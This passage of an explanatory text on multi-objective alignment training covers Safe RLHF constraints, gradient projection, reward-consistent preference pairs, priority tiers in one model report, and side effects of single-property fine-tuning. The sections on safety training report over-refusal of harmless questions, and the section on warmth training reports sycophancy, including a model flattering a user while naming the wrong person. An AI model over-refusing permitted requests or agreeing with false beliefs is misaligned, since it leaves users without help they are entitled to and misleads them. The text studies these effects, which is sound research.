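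If R is the helpfulness reward, C is the cost and b is the limit, the aim is to

maximise the average of R, subject to the average of C ≤ b.

The Lagrangian turns this into a single expression:

L = average R − λ · (average C − b), with λ ≥ 0.

Training changes the model to raise L, while the multiplier λ moves in the direction that lowers L. At any one moment this is an ordinary blended reward, R − λC, but λ follows the model's behaviour. The update is

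ln(new λ) = ln(λ) + α · λ · (average C − b),

where α is a learning rate and the average is a moving one over recent responses. In the later rounds α was 0.04. If λ is 1 and the average cost is 2 above the limit, λ rises to e^0.08, or 1.08. If the average cost is 2 below the limit, λ falls to 0.92. The researchers also divided the combined update by 1 + λ to stop it growing with the multiplier. Helpfulness and harm therefore have equal weight at λ = 1, while at λ = 3 harm has 75% of the weight.

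This method prioritizes safety until the average cost falls to the limit. Helpfulness can then improve as long as the cost stays within the limit. In the third round, when the model was already fairly safe, training mostly raised helpfulness.

Dai and colleagues first required every response to meet the cost limit, but reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, so they applied the limit to the average cost instead. Suppose that the limit is 0, nine responses have a cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of 8. The average is −0.1 and the batch complies, although one response in ten is seriously harmful. A stricter limit leaves some margin, and the researchers lowered theirs from 0 to −3 after the first round. The gate in *Llama 2*, by contrast, applied its threshold to each response. Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the finished model will meet even the average limit, as *Reinforcement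 Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out.

Over three rounds of training that started from the small model Alpaca-7B, the share of responses that annotators called harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human raters also found the final model more helpful. But each round added new preference labels, and the last two added new prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers, so these gains cannot be attributed to the multiplier alone.

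A closer test compares Safe RLHF with seven fixed weights on harm, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less, or of 5 or more, improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but still improved the model less than Safe RLHF did, as judged by GPT-4. In the idealised problem, however, a fixed weight equal to the multiplier's final value would lead to the same best model, and the researchers tried no fixed weight between 2 and 5. Safe RLHF's main benefit may therefore be that it finds a suitable weight without a search.

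Part of Safe RLHF's benefit came from asking annotators about helpfulness and safety separately. They agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.7% when asked for one overall preference. Training on the overall preference noticeably improved helpfulness, but it improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did.

### Why constrained training can oscillate

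The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned penalty for violating the constraint, and compares its update to integral control, in which a controller responds to accumulated error. The multiplier keeps rising while the model violates the constraint, so it is at its highest when the model finally complies. That high weight can push the model much further than the constraint requires, perhaps into over-refusal, before the multiplier has had time to fall. Helpfulness then recovers, the model violates the constraint again, and the cycle repeats. One remedy adds two terms to the controller, one for the size of the current violation and one for how fast it is changing, so that the multiplier can start to fall before the model overshoots.

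*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) shows the problem in its simplest form. Suppose we adjust x to raise the product xy and y to lower it. The balance point is x = y = 0. If both variables take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, each step multiplies their distance from that point by √1.01. They spiral outward, and after 200 steps they are 2.7 times as far away as when they started.

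Averaging over all the steps can still give a good answer in problems of this type, but developers deploy the last model of a run, not an average. Li and colleagues therefore adjust each update to the model for the predicted next change in the multiplier, and each update to the multiplier for the predicted next change in the model. They prove that the last step then converges to the best solution if training can set the probability of each response freely. For a real language model, whose responses share parameters, they prove only that the last step ends up near the best solution.

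Their proof assumes that some model can meet all the limits with room to spare. If no model can, nothing stops the multiplier in Safe RLHF from rising, and helpfulness ends up with almost no weight. A multiplier that never settles is therefore a sign that the limits may be incompatible.

Other researchers avoid a multiplier that changes during training. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, argues that Lagrangian methods often oscillate or satisfy their constraints only weakly. His alternative for language models, MOPO, maximises one primary objective while keeping the others above adjustable thresholds, and it computes each update with an exact formula.

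Lu and Jiang also included a Lagrangian method among the nine algorithms they tested for interference. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, its final accuracy of 44% was one of the two highest, but it was still at least ten points below the method's peak.

### Raising a weight before an objective falls

Lu and Jiang designed their own method, COVER, to act on an early warning instead of a limit. According to their covariance law, an objective should rise if its score has a positive covariance with the blended score. COVER tracks a version of this covariance for each objective, measured against the advantages that GRPO-style training actually uses, and smooths it over recent batches. The developer sets a target for it. When the smoothed covariance c falls below its target c*, the objective's weight changes by

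new weight = old weight × exp(η · (c* − c)),

where η is a learning rate. With a target of 0.20, a covariance of 0.15 and η = 1, the weight would rise by about 5%. When c is at or above the target, the weight stays the same. COVER never lowers a weight, although raising one reduces the others' share of the total.

The method favours whichever objective is furthest below its target, so it has no fixed order of priority. But the developer's choice of targets can reintroduce a fixed order, as the experiments on MATH-500 show. Lu and Jiang varied the accuracy target when training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, and the table gives averages over three runs.

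| Target for accuracy | Final accuracy (%) | Fall from peak (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (same as equal weights) | 35.8 | 14.9 |
| 0.15 | 35.1 | 16.5 |
| 0.20 | 38.9 | 12.8 |
| 0.30 | 38.3 | 11.7 |
| 0.40 | 43.5 | 10.1 |

The covariance for accuracy usually lay between 0.05 and 0.16. A target of 0.15, near the top of that range, did not help. Targets of 0.20 and above were out of reach, so COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every step. At 0.40, accuracy ended with 74% of the total weight, and the conciseness score fell from 0.959 to 0.859. With a target that high, COVER works much like a schedule that steadily favours accuracy, so the developer has in effect chosen to prioritise accuracy. The higher weight mostly delayed the start of the decline from step 30 to about step 100.

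On MBPP, a set of programming problems, the share of programs passing their tests fell by 9.0 points with COVER instead of 14.1. The weight on passing rose from 50% to 63%, which again lowered conciseness, from 0.864 to 0.720.

Low covariance does not always indicate interference. On GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics problems that had shown no interference, the covariance for accuracy shrank once accuracy levelled off near its maximum, and COVER raised the weight on accuracy in 77% of steps. This did little harm, as accuracy ended at 83.0%, compared with 84.8% under equal weights. COVER also needs time to take effect, and it did not prevent the collapse in the summarisation task. On Qwen2.5-7B-Base, only one of the targets tested reliably reduced the fall in accuracy and also improved the final result.

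### Removing the conflicting part of an update

Methods that adjust weights still add the scores together before computing an update. A gradient method instead computes a separate gradient for each objective, which is the direction that would raise that objective fastest, and checks whether the gradients conflict. Two gradients conflict if their dot product is negative, so a small step along one would lower the other's objective.

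Suppose a model has only two parameters, and the gradients for factuality and tone are (1, 0) and (−2, 1). Their dot product is −2, so they conflict. Their sum, (−1, 1), has a dot product of −1 with the factuality gradient, so a step along the sum lowers factuality.

Projection removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other. For gradients g₁ and g₂ with a negative dot product, the new version of g₁ is

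g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / |g₂|²) g₂.

Here |g₂|² is 5, so the factuality gradient becomes (1, 0) + 0.4 × (−2, 1) = (0.2, 0.4). The same calculation with the roles reversed turns the tone gradient into (0, 1). The sum is now (0.2, 1.4), which helps both objectives.

A developer who wants to prioritize factuality can keep the factuality gradient unchanged and project only the tone gradient, or do the opposite to favour tone. The last two columns give the dot product of each step with each of the original gradients. Up to a common factor, this is approximately how much a small step changes the corresponding objective.

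| Method | Step | Effect on factuality | Effect on tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (−1, 1) | −1.0 | +3.0 |
| Project both gradients | (0.2, 1.4) | +0.2 | +1.0 |
| Project tone only (factuality has priority) | (1, 1) | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| Project factuality only (tone has priority) | (−1.8, 1.4) | −1.8 | +5.0 |

Projecting both gradients is meant to keep either objective from falling, but it reduces the total gain. The two objectives rise by a total of 1.2 after projection, compared with 2.0 under the plain sum. Projecting only one gradient protects the primary objective but lets the other fall.

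These effects hold for small steps, before the optimiser rescales the update. With three or more objectives, removing a conflict with one gradient can create a conflict with another, so the first-order guarantee for two objectives doesn't apply.

### Projection in separate parts of the network

A language model consists largely of layers of attention and MLP blocks, and two objectives may conflict in some blocks and agree in others. Projecting the whole gradient at once changes the update to every block, including those without a conflict. It can also miss a conflict in one block if the others agree strongly enough to make the dot product of the two full gradients positive.

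In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (February 2026), Cai, Liang and colleagues therefore apply projection to each module separately. They trained two models, each on both mathematics problems, with a reward for correct answers, and chat prompts, with a preference reward. The table compares plain mixing, projection of the whole gradient and projection by module. The last column also includes instruction following, as well as general knowledge and reasoning.

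| Model | Method | Mathematics | Chat | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Plain mixing | 34.1 | 23.4 | 25.9 |
| | Whole gradient | 37.3 | 28.5 | 30.1 |
| | By module | 33.5 | 32.8 | 30.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Plain mixing | 58.9 | 38.0 | 40.4 |
| | Whole gradient | 58.7 | 49.4 | 44.2 |
| | By module | 60.0 | 50.6 | 44.9 |

Modular projection raised the overall average by 4.3 points on Llama and 4.5 on Qwen. Most of this gain came from projection itself, since working module by module added only 0.1 points on Llama and 0.7 on Qwen over projecting the whole gradient. Modular projection had a clearer advantage when Cai and colleagues added instruction following as a third training task. On Llama, plain mixing then averaged 27.3, whole-gradient projection 30.3 and modular projection 32.6.

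On Qwen, the modular method raised the AlpacaEval score from 26.2 to 59.3 but raised the other two chat benchmarks by only 1.2 and 3.5 points, so the chat results call for some caution. Llama's mathematics score was slightly lower with the modular method than with plain mixing. Because each prompt had a single reward, the experiment tested conflicts between different tasks but not cases where objectives disagree about the same response, as they do on a prompt like the garlic one.

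The same paper compares mixed training with training in sequence, a comparison that the section on the order of stages takes up.

### When the gradients already agree

*ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) addresses conflict within a single response. Every response gets two scores, and each score produces its own gradient. When the gradients conflict, ORPG projects both if the objectives have equal standing, or only the secondary one if the developer has set a priority.

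ORPG also adjusts the step when the gradients are compatible, because a much larger gradient can still dominate the sum. Suppose the factuality gradient has length 4 and the tone gradient has length 1. In the plain sum, factuality has four times as much influence on the step's direction. ORPG computes an alternative direction after raising each gradient's length to a power q between 0 and 1. With q = ½, the lengths become 2 and 1, so factuality has only twice as much influence. The final step lies between the plain sum and this alternative, and is closer to the alternative when the gradients align better. ORPG rescales the step to the length of the plain sum, so balancing the objectives doesn't make it larger.

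The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on general instructions, using a helpfulness model and a cost model like those in Safe RLHF. They then removed parts of the method in turn.

| Version | Usefulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Full ORPG | 5.589 | 6.904 |
| Without projection | 5.563 | 6.859 |
| Without balancing of compatible gradients | 5.212 | 6.710 |
| Without either (plain sum of gradients) | 5.193 | 6.695 |

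In this experiment, balancing compatible gradients mattered far more than projecting conflicting ones. Removing the balancing lowered usefulness by about 0.38 and harmlessness by 0.19, while removing projection lowered them by only 0.03 and 0.05.

The main reason is that the two gradients were compatible through most of training. Full ORPG used projection on only 6.5% of updates on average. In the version with projection but no balancing, the gradients never conflicted, so projection did nothing and the scores stayed close to those of the plain sum. This result may not carry over to harmful requests, where Lee and colleagues found that scores for harmlessness and helpfulness were strongly opposed.

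Projection did matter in mathematics, where Fang and colleagues gave correctness priority over brevity. Full ORPG was 1.2 points more accurate than the version without projection. It reached 66.7%, slightly above the original model, with answers 19% shorter. GRPO and GDPO shortened answers further but lost about five or more points of accuracy.

Checking for conflicting gradients misses some interference. Lu and Jiang found that accuracy could fall even when the gradients did not strongly conflict. On both Qwen2.5 models, it fell at least ten points from its peak under all four gradient methods they tested, though none used projection. Gradient methods also need a separate backward pass for each objective, which COVER avoids.

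### Training on pairs where the objectives agree

A developer can instead remove conflicts from the data. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses, without a separate reward, to make the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. If the preferred response is more helpful but less safe, training on the pair teaches the model to give up safety for helpfulness.

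In *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency*, Xu, Tong and colleagues (2026) call a pair of responses reward-consistent if the preferred one scores higher on every objective. In HelpSteer2, a widely used preference dataset, 60% of pairs were not reward-consistent for helpfulness and harmlessness. To test whether such pairs do damage, the researchers took a model already trained to be harmless and trained it for helpfulness on different parts of another dataset. They measured the harmless rate on harmful requests and the helpful win rate against the model before any preference training.

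| Training data for helpfulness | Harmless rate (%) | Helpful win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4 | 35.9 |
| All pairs | 56.5 | 72.3 |
| Inconsistent pairs only | 43.1 | 74.1 |
| Consistent pairs only | 91.0 | 43.4 |

Training on the consistent pairs preserved harmlessness but improved helpfulness much less, possibly because there were fewer of them. Xu and colleagues therefore generate new pairs. For each prompt, they sample eight responses from the model, add the original two and score all ten on every objective. They then keep the consistent pair with the largest gap in weighted total score.

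When the researchers trained a Llama 3 model on both objectives at once, the original data gave a harmless rate of 56.2% and a helpful win rate of 71.1%. Their method raised these to 96.3% and 77.0%, but much of the improvement came from generating new responses. A simpler method also samples responses, but pairs the one with the highest average score with the one with the lowest, whether or not the objectives agree. It reached 94.0% and 70.1%, so requiring agreement added about two points of harmlessness and seven of helpfulness. When the researchers added truthfulness as a third objective, requiring agreement raised all three measures by 2.7 to 4.4 points over the simpler method.

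Reward consistency leaves out examples where the objectives conflict, so developers don't have to decide which objective should win. This can exclude useful comparisons, as it does for the garlic prompt. Under the strict definition, none of the six possible pairs of replies qualifies, because each pair has either a tie or a disagreement on one of the three scores. If ties count as agreement, the model can learn to prefer the gentle correction to the blunt one and to the refusal. But because the warm falsehood has a higher tone score than the gentle correction, the model still can't learn directly to prefer the correction to the falsehood, which is the preference a developer would most want it to learn.

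The researchers allow some slightly inconsistent pairs. Adding 5–10% improved helpfulness but slightly reduced harmlessness, and above 20% harmlessness could fall below that of the other methods. A developer could use such pairs for conflicts with a clear right answer, such as when a truthful reply is less comforting than a false one.

### Beam's tiers, and what the optimiser sees

Reflection AI wrote down which objectives should win before training Beam. The *Beam Model Technical Report* arranges them in three tiers:

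- Invariants, which the model should follow without exception, are safety and the model's identity as an AI assistant. No instruction or lower principle may override them.
- Commitments, which the model should always strive to uphold, are accuracy and instruction following.
- Defaults, which apply in the absence of other instructions, cover helpfulness, including how thorough, efficient and consistent a response is.

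The order gives a clear answer for the garlic prompt. Safety requires the model to urge treatment, even though the user has asked only for reassurance. If a user instead asked the model to confirm a harmless misconception, accuracy and instruction following would conflict, and the tiers alone would not rank one above the other because both are commitments.

A written priority affects training only if the developer builds it into the prompts, responses or rewards, because the optimiser receives nothing else. Giving the higher priority a large weight may not be enough. Suppose safety has a weight of 10 and helpfulness a weight of 1, with both scores between 0 and 1. A response that scores 0.05 lower on safety but 0.6 higher on helpfulness loses 0.5 and gains 0.6 in weighted reward, so training still favours the less safe response. An accurate gate or a strict limit would come closer to the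 written priority.

Beam's rewards only partly follow the tiers. Separate tasks train safety, accuracy, instruction following and helpfulness, so most updates involve no direct ranking between the tiers. On ordinary conversation prompts, safety and correctness are only two of the preference judge's nine attributes, and the published list does not rank them.

The amount of data does not follow the tiers either. In the supervised stage, examples aimed specifically at the two invariants made up about 2% of the alignment expert's training examples, while multi-turn conversations made up 15%. A principle's place in the hierarchy is therefore a weak indicator of how strongly training reinforces it. These shares are not evidence of neglect, since an important behaviour may need only a few examples.

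The needless follow-up questions that Beam picked up from tool-use training are an example of the same gap. Nothing in the tiers required them, and Reflection AI reduced them by changing the reward. The company says its principles were often in tension, and it used short training runs with regular human evaluation to adjust the balance between them.

A priority can also be lost when developers choose between finished models. Reflection AI aimed to improve an internal summary score that averaged results within categories such as safety and instruction following, then weighted the categories equally. On that score, a gain in instruction following could offset an equal loss in safety, even though the written tiers put safety first.

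## Side effects of a training pass devoted to one property

Developers sometimes train a finished model on one property alone, for example to make it friendlier or to restore its refusals. This avoids weighing one score against another, but leaves the other properties without rewards or examples to protect them. Because every behaviour depends on the same weights, changing one can affect the others.

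### Training for warmth

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether changing a model's tone affects its factual accuracy. They fine-tuned five models that had already been post-trained: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o.

The training data came from 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, containing 3,667 responses. The researchers sampled equally from several kinds of request, including factual questions, creative writing, code and advice. GPT-4o then rewrote each response in a warmer style, with instructions to keep its meaning and facts. After two passes through this data, the models' answers scored much higher on an automated measure of warmth, and human raters found them warmer too.

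The researchers compared each warm model with its original on four sets of questions with known answers. One set had 125 questions about conspiracy theories, and the other three had 500 questions each.

| Questions | Rise in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge (MedQA) | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories (MASK Disinformation) | 5.4 |
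| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 4.9 |

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, and warmth training raised the probability of an error by 7.4 percentage points on average. The abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, which must describe particular models or prompts, because the average rise on plain questions was below 10 points in all four sets.

The gap between warm and original models changed when the researchers added a personal statement or a false belief to the question.

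| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These estimates come from separate statistical models, so small differences between rows mean little. Anger, happiness and closeness to the model did not significantly change the gap. The garlic prompt combines a false belief with fear, an emotion the study did not test, but it resembles the conditions in which the warm models did worst.

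### Why accuracy fell when the facts stayed the same

Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and grade-school math, except that Llama-3.1-8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests at similar rates. Their answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters instead of 877, but adjusting for length only reduced the rise in errors from 7.4 points to 7.0.

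The most informative check was to train three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, which was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Error rates changed by between a 3-point rise and a 13-point fall, depending on the model and the type of prompt. The cold models made significantly fewer errors than the warm ones in 79% of the comparisons. Fine-tuning on these conversations therefore did not damage accuracy by itself. The comparison is less exact for GPT-4o, because the cold version needed a lower learning rate to keep training stable.

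The preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) includes the instructions GPT-4o followed to rewrite the training data. GPT-4o had to preserve every fact and change only the style. But for the warm version, it also had to write like the user's closest and most supportive friend, offer reassurance and validate the user's feelings. For the cold version, it had to remove reassurance and validation. The experiment therefore compared more than friendly and neutral wording, because the warm data also taught the models to take the user's side.

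A model trained on factually correct examples can still give wrong answers later, because SFT never tests how it responds to prompts outside those examples. Ordinary conversations with ChatGPT probably include few users who insist on something false, so the warm models' training data would have contained few friendly corrections. When a sad user then states a false belief, the model has to apply its new style to an unfamiliar case.

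Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two reasons why training a model to be warm might also make it agree with users more. In the human conversations that models learn from, people often soften or hide the truth to protect a relationship. Raters in earlier preference training may also have rewarded warmth over correctness. In either case, the model would already associate warmth with agreement, and warmth training would strengthen both.

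A test without training supports this explanation. The researchers put similar warmth instructions in the system prompts of three original models. Accuracy fell again, though less consistently, with drops of up to 14 points for Qwen2.5-32B and 12 for Llama-3.1-70B when users stated false beliefs. The models' weights were unchanged, so errors that GPT-4o might have introduced while rewriting the training data cannot explain these drops.

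A link between warmth and agreement explains errors on plain trivia questions less well, because the user has said nothing to agree with. One published example suggests that a warm model can express agreement anyway. When asked who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000, the warm Mistral-Small apologised for an earlier mix-up, told the user they were absolutely right and named John Swinney. The correct answer is Alex Salmond, whom Swinney succeeded.

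### The safety tax

Safety training can have a similar effect on reasoning. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied models trained to work through problems at length before answering. This training had made the models better at mathematics and science but also more willing to answer harmful questions. The researchers then safety-trained each model by fine-tuning it for five passes on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses.

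The table shows the results for s1.1-32B with two datasets, DirectRefusal and SafeChain. In DirectRefusal, the same short piece of reasoning comes before every refusal. SafeChain contains long reasoning written by another model. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. The last column is the share of 1,000 harmful questions that received a harmful answer.

| Model | AIME (%) | GPQA (%) | MATH-500 (%) | Average (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
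|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Safety training with DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered reasoning accuracy by 31 points and left the model worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training. Training with SafeChain halved the rate of harmful answers and lowered reasoning accuracy by 7 points. Huang and colleagues called this loss of reasoning the "safety tax" and said the trade-off seemed unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training.

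Their results for two other models weaken the case that the trade-off is unavoidable. SafeChain lowered LIMO-32B's GPQA score by 8 points without making the model safer, as harmful answers rose slightly from 29.5% to 30.5%. On a 32B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, it lowered the score by only 1 point, although it also reduced harmful answers by less than on s1.1-32B. A related DeepSeek model had written SafeChain's responses, and the researchers guessed that safety data harms reasoning less when it resembles the model's own writing.

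### Rewriting safety data in the model's own words

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested that guess in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. Before fine-tuning a model, they had it restate each training example's reasoning and answer in its own words. They kept the original text if the rewrite was too long or commented on the rewriting task. They fine-tuned s1.1-7B on three safety datasets, with and without rewriting. The table gives averages over four reasoning benchmarks and three safety benchmarks.

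| Safety data | Reasoning, original text (%) | Reasoning, rewritten text (%) | Safe responses, original text (%) | Safe responses, rewritten text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on reasoning and gave safe responses 38.3% of the time. Rewriting recovered more than half of the lost reasoning accuracy on DirectRefusal and R1-ACT, with little or no loss of safety, but only a fifth on STAR-1. On the larger s1.1-32B, DirectRefusal lowered the reasoning average from 68.4% to 47.0%, and rewriting brought it back to 60.1%.

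Xie and colleagues also varied the amount of rewriting. With 600 DirectRefusal examples, reasoning accuracy rose from 29.0% when none were rewritten to 66.4% when all were. With more rewriting, the trained model's solutions to math problems became more like the original model's. That similarity is weaker evidence about the cause, because a model that has lost some of its reasoning ability will write different solutions whatever caused the loss. Rewriting also replaces DirectRefusal's single fixed thought with more varied reasoning, so some of the benefit may come from removing a template that taught the model to think briefly.

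### Generating safety data from the model itself

A developer can have the model write refusals from scratch instead of rewriting someone else's. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) added an instruction before each harmful prompt, saying that the prompt was harmful and should be refused. The model reasoned about the request and usually refused. A safety classifier removed unsafe responses, and the researchers then trained the model to give the remaining ones without the instruction. They also trained it on harmless prompts paired with its ordinary answers.

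The paper gives a mathematical argument for this approach. It uses Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Let α be the probability that the original model's response to a prompt passes the safety filter. For any set of training responses that all pass,

KL(training responses ‖ original model) = −log α + KL(training responses ‖ filtered model).

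The change from safety training is the sum of two terms. The first is the change that safety requires, which no choice of training text can reduce. The second is the extra change from training on responses in proportions that differ from those of the filtered model, which is the original model with unsafe responses removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose a model complies with a harmful request 80% of the time, refuses with an explanation 15% of the time and refuses curtly 5% of the time. Then α is 0.2, and the first term is −log 0.2, or 1.61. Training on the model's own refusals, three explained ones for every curt one, adds nothing to this. Training only on curt refusals adds log(1/0.25), or 1.39, for a total of 3.00. Both datasets are safe, but the second requires almost twice as large a change.

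The refusal instruction can change the model's mix of refusals, so the method only approximates the ideal. But without the instruction, the model may produce too few refusals to learn from. When the researchers sampled five responses per prompt without it and kept only prompts for which all five were safe, training did not make Qwen3-8B safer. The model in the example above would give five safe responses to its harmful prompt only 0.03% of the time, so this filter would keep mostly prompts the model already handled well.

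The table shows results for two of the seven models tested. HarmBench measures harmful answers, and XSTest contains harmless questions that sound dangerous.

| Model | Safety data | Reasoning average (%) | Harmful answers on HarmBench (%) | Harmless XSTest questions refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 74.5 | 38.2 | 0.8 |
| | DirectRefusal | 74.3 | 33.1 | 32.0 |
| | SafeChain | 73.9 | 43.7 | 2.0 |
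| | STAR-1 | 74.6 | 33.7 | 6.8 |
| | ThinkSafe | 77.2 | 9.6 | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | None | 67.7 | 52.3 | 0.4 |
| | DirectRefusal | 62.9 | 32.4 | 50.0 |
| | SafeChain | 64.1 | 44.5 | 1.6 |
| | STAR-1 | 64.5 | 21.3 | 12.0 |
| | ThinkSafe | 67.6 | 27.1 | 1.6 |

ThinkSafe's own data left reasoning intact on both models. It also made Qwen3-4B much safer than the other datasets did, though STAR-1 did better on the DeepSeek model. The safety results may somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because versions of the same classifier, Llama Guard 3, filtered its training data and judged the answers for harm.

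In a further experiment, the researchers exchanged data between two models of similar size. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points on reasoning when it trained on responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B. Similar size is therefore not enough to make one model's responses suitable for training another. But the DeepSeek model was also weaker at reasoning, and it had answered the harmless prompts too, so some of the loss could come from imitating worse answers.

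Training on unfamiliar text does not always harm a model's reasoning. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model, with 1 meaning that the model predicts every token with certainty. For Qwen3-1.7B, STAR-1's responses had a perplexity of 7.35, compared with 1.55 for ThinkSafe's. Yet the model averaged 65.0% on reasoning after training on STAR-1, compared with 64.9% before training and 64.4% with ThinkSafe.

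### How the training method changes the loss

Training on DirectRefusal lowered s1.1-32B's reasoning score by 31 points in *Safety Tax*, but lowered Qwen3-4B's by only 0.2 points in *THINKSAFE*. The two papers used different training methods as well as different models. In *Safety Tax*, Huang and colleagues updated every weight, while in *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

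Xie and colleagues tried both approaches on the same model, s1.1-7B, with the same rewritten DirectRefusal data. Updating every weight lowered the reasoning average from 57.8% to 48.7%. With a memory-saving version of LoRA and a learning rate one-fifth as high, the average was 59.2%, and 98.7% of responses on the safety benchmarks were safe. The model could therefore learn to refuse without measurable loss of reasoning. However, LoRA depended on text familiar to the model, and training on the original DirectRefusal text did not change the safety scores.

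Reinforcement learning also avoids training on unfamiliar text, because the model learns from its own responses. Lee, Park and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B with GRPO, rewarding only safety and correct format. Its average reasoning score still rose slightly, from 45.0% to 45.7%, and the combined rate of harmful answers and needless refusals fell from 48.2% to 37.0%. ThinkSafe reduced that rate further, to 29.7%, in about a seventh of the time, but lowered the average reasoning score by one point.

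In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) attribute the tax to conflicting gradients instead. Their method therefore trains on safety and reasoning problems together and applies the projection described earlier to the safety gradient only, which gives reasoning priority. If the conflict were severe, the projection would remove most of the safety gradient, so the method also selects the reasoning problems that conflict least with that gradient.

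The safety reward has four parts, which score whether the reasoning assesses the request's safety, whether any of the response is harmful, whether the reasoning and answer are consistent, and whether a refusal offers useful advice. Sun and colleagues report strong safety, less over-refusal and no loss of general reasoning on models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters.

This explanation is compatible with the one based on unfamiliar text, since unfamiliar text could make the gradients conflict. However, SAVeR² begins by fine-tuning on safety reasoning from a stronger model, the kind of data Xie and colleagues found harmful. The later stage trains on reasoning problems throughout, which may repair that damage even without projection. The success of the whole method therefore doesn't establish that conflicting gradients caused the original loss.

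### Safety training and over-refusal

Qwen3-4B trained on DirectRefusal with LoRA kept its reasoning but refused 32% of the harmless XSTest questions. A gentler training method does not help much with over-refusal if every example trains the model to refuse.

Xie and colleagues found that a few training examples can be enough to cause over-refusal. Training s1.1-7B on ten examples from DirectRefusal raised its share of safe responses from 38.3% to 89.3%, but reduced the share of harmless XSTest questions it answered from 100% to 51.8%. With 1,000 examples, it answered 49.8%, so the additional data hardly changed over-refusal.

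The mix of examples mattered more. The full R1-ACT dataset includes harmful and harmless requests, each labeled as one or the other in the reasoning. The model answered 81.2% of the XSTest questions after training on the full dataset, but only 43.8% after training on ten R1-ACT examples, all of them harmful. From those ten examples, it had learned to attach the same stock phrases to almost anything that resembled a harmful request.

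Beam's safety training included both harmful and harmless requests, but reinforcement learning still made its alignment expert answer 10.5% fewer harmless requests, while it refused or redirected 8.3% more harmful ones. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, merging this expert with the agentic one then lowered the rate of refusing or redirecting harmful requests by 4.4% and raised the rate of answering harmless ones by 9.9% (all four changes are relative). The released model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones. If all these figures come from the same evaluation, we can use them to estimate the earlier rates.

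| Stage | Harmful requests refused or redirected (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT (estimated) | 86 | 83 |
| After reinforcement learning (estimated) | 93 | 74 |
| After merging | 88.9 | 81.5 |

Reinforcement learning raised performance on harmful requests by about 7 points and lowered it on harmless ones by about 9. Merging then reversed 4 points of the gain and 7 of the loss. The released model was about 3 points better than the SFT model on harmful requests and 1 point worse on harmless ones. Reflection AI saw the same pattern of loss and recovery throughout Beam's development.

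The high proportion of harmful prompts in the safety data is a plausible cause of the loss. Reflection AI also removed prompts that the SFT model already handled reliably, so the safety data gave the model little practice at answering the easiest harmless requests. Safety tasks may not be the only cause, because the same run also rewarded the model for abstaining when it was unsure of a fact.

In an early version of the recipe, Reflection AI increased the alignment expert from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters without changing its data or training. Over-refusal fell by 48.7% in relative terms, while performance on harmful requests fell by 3.1%. The larger model seems to have been better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but some of the drop in over-refusal may reflect a greater willingness to answer, since performance on harmful requests also fell slightly.

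### Which losses come from the objective

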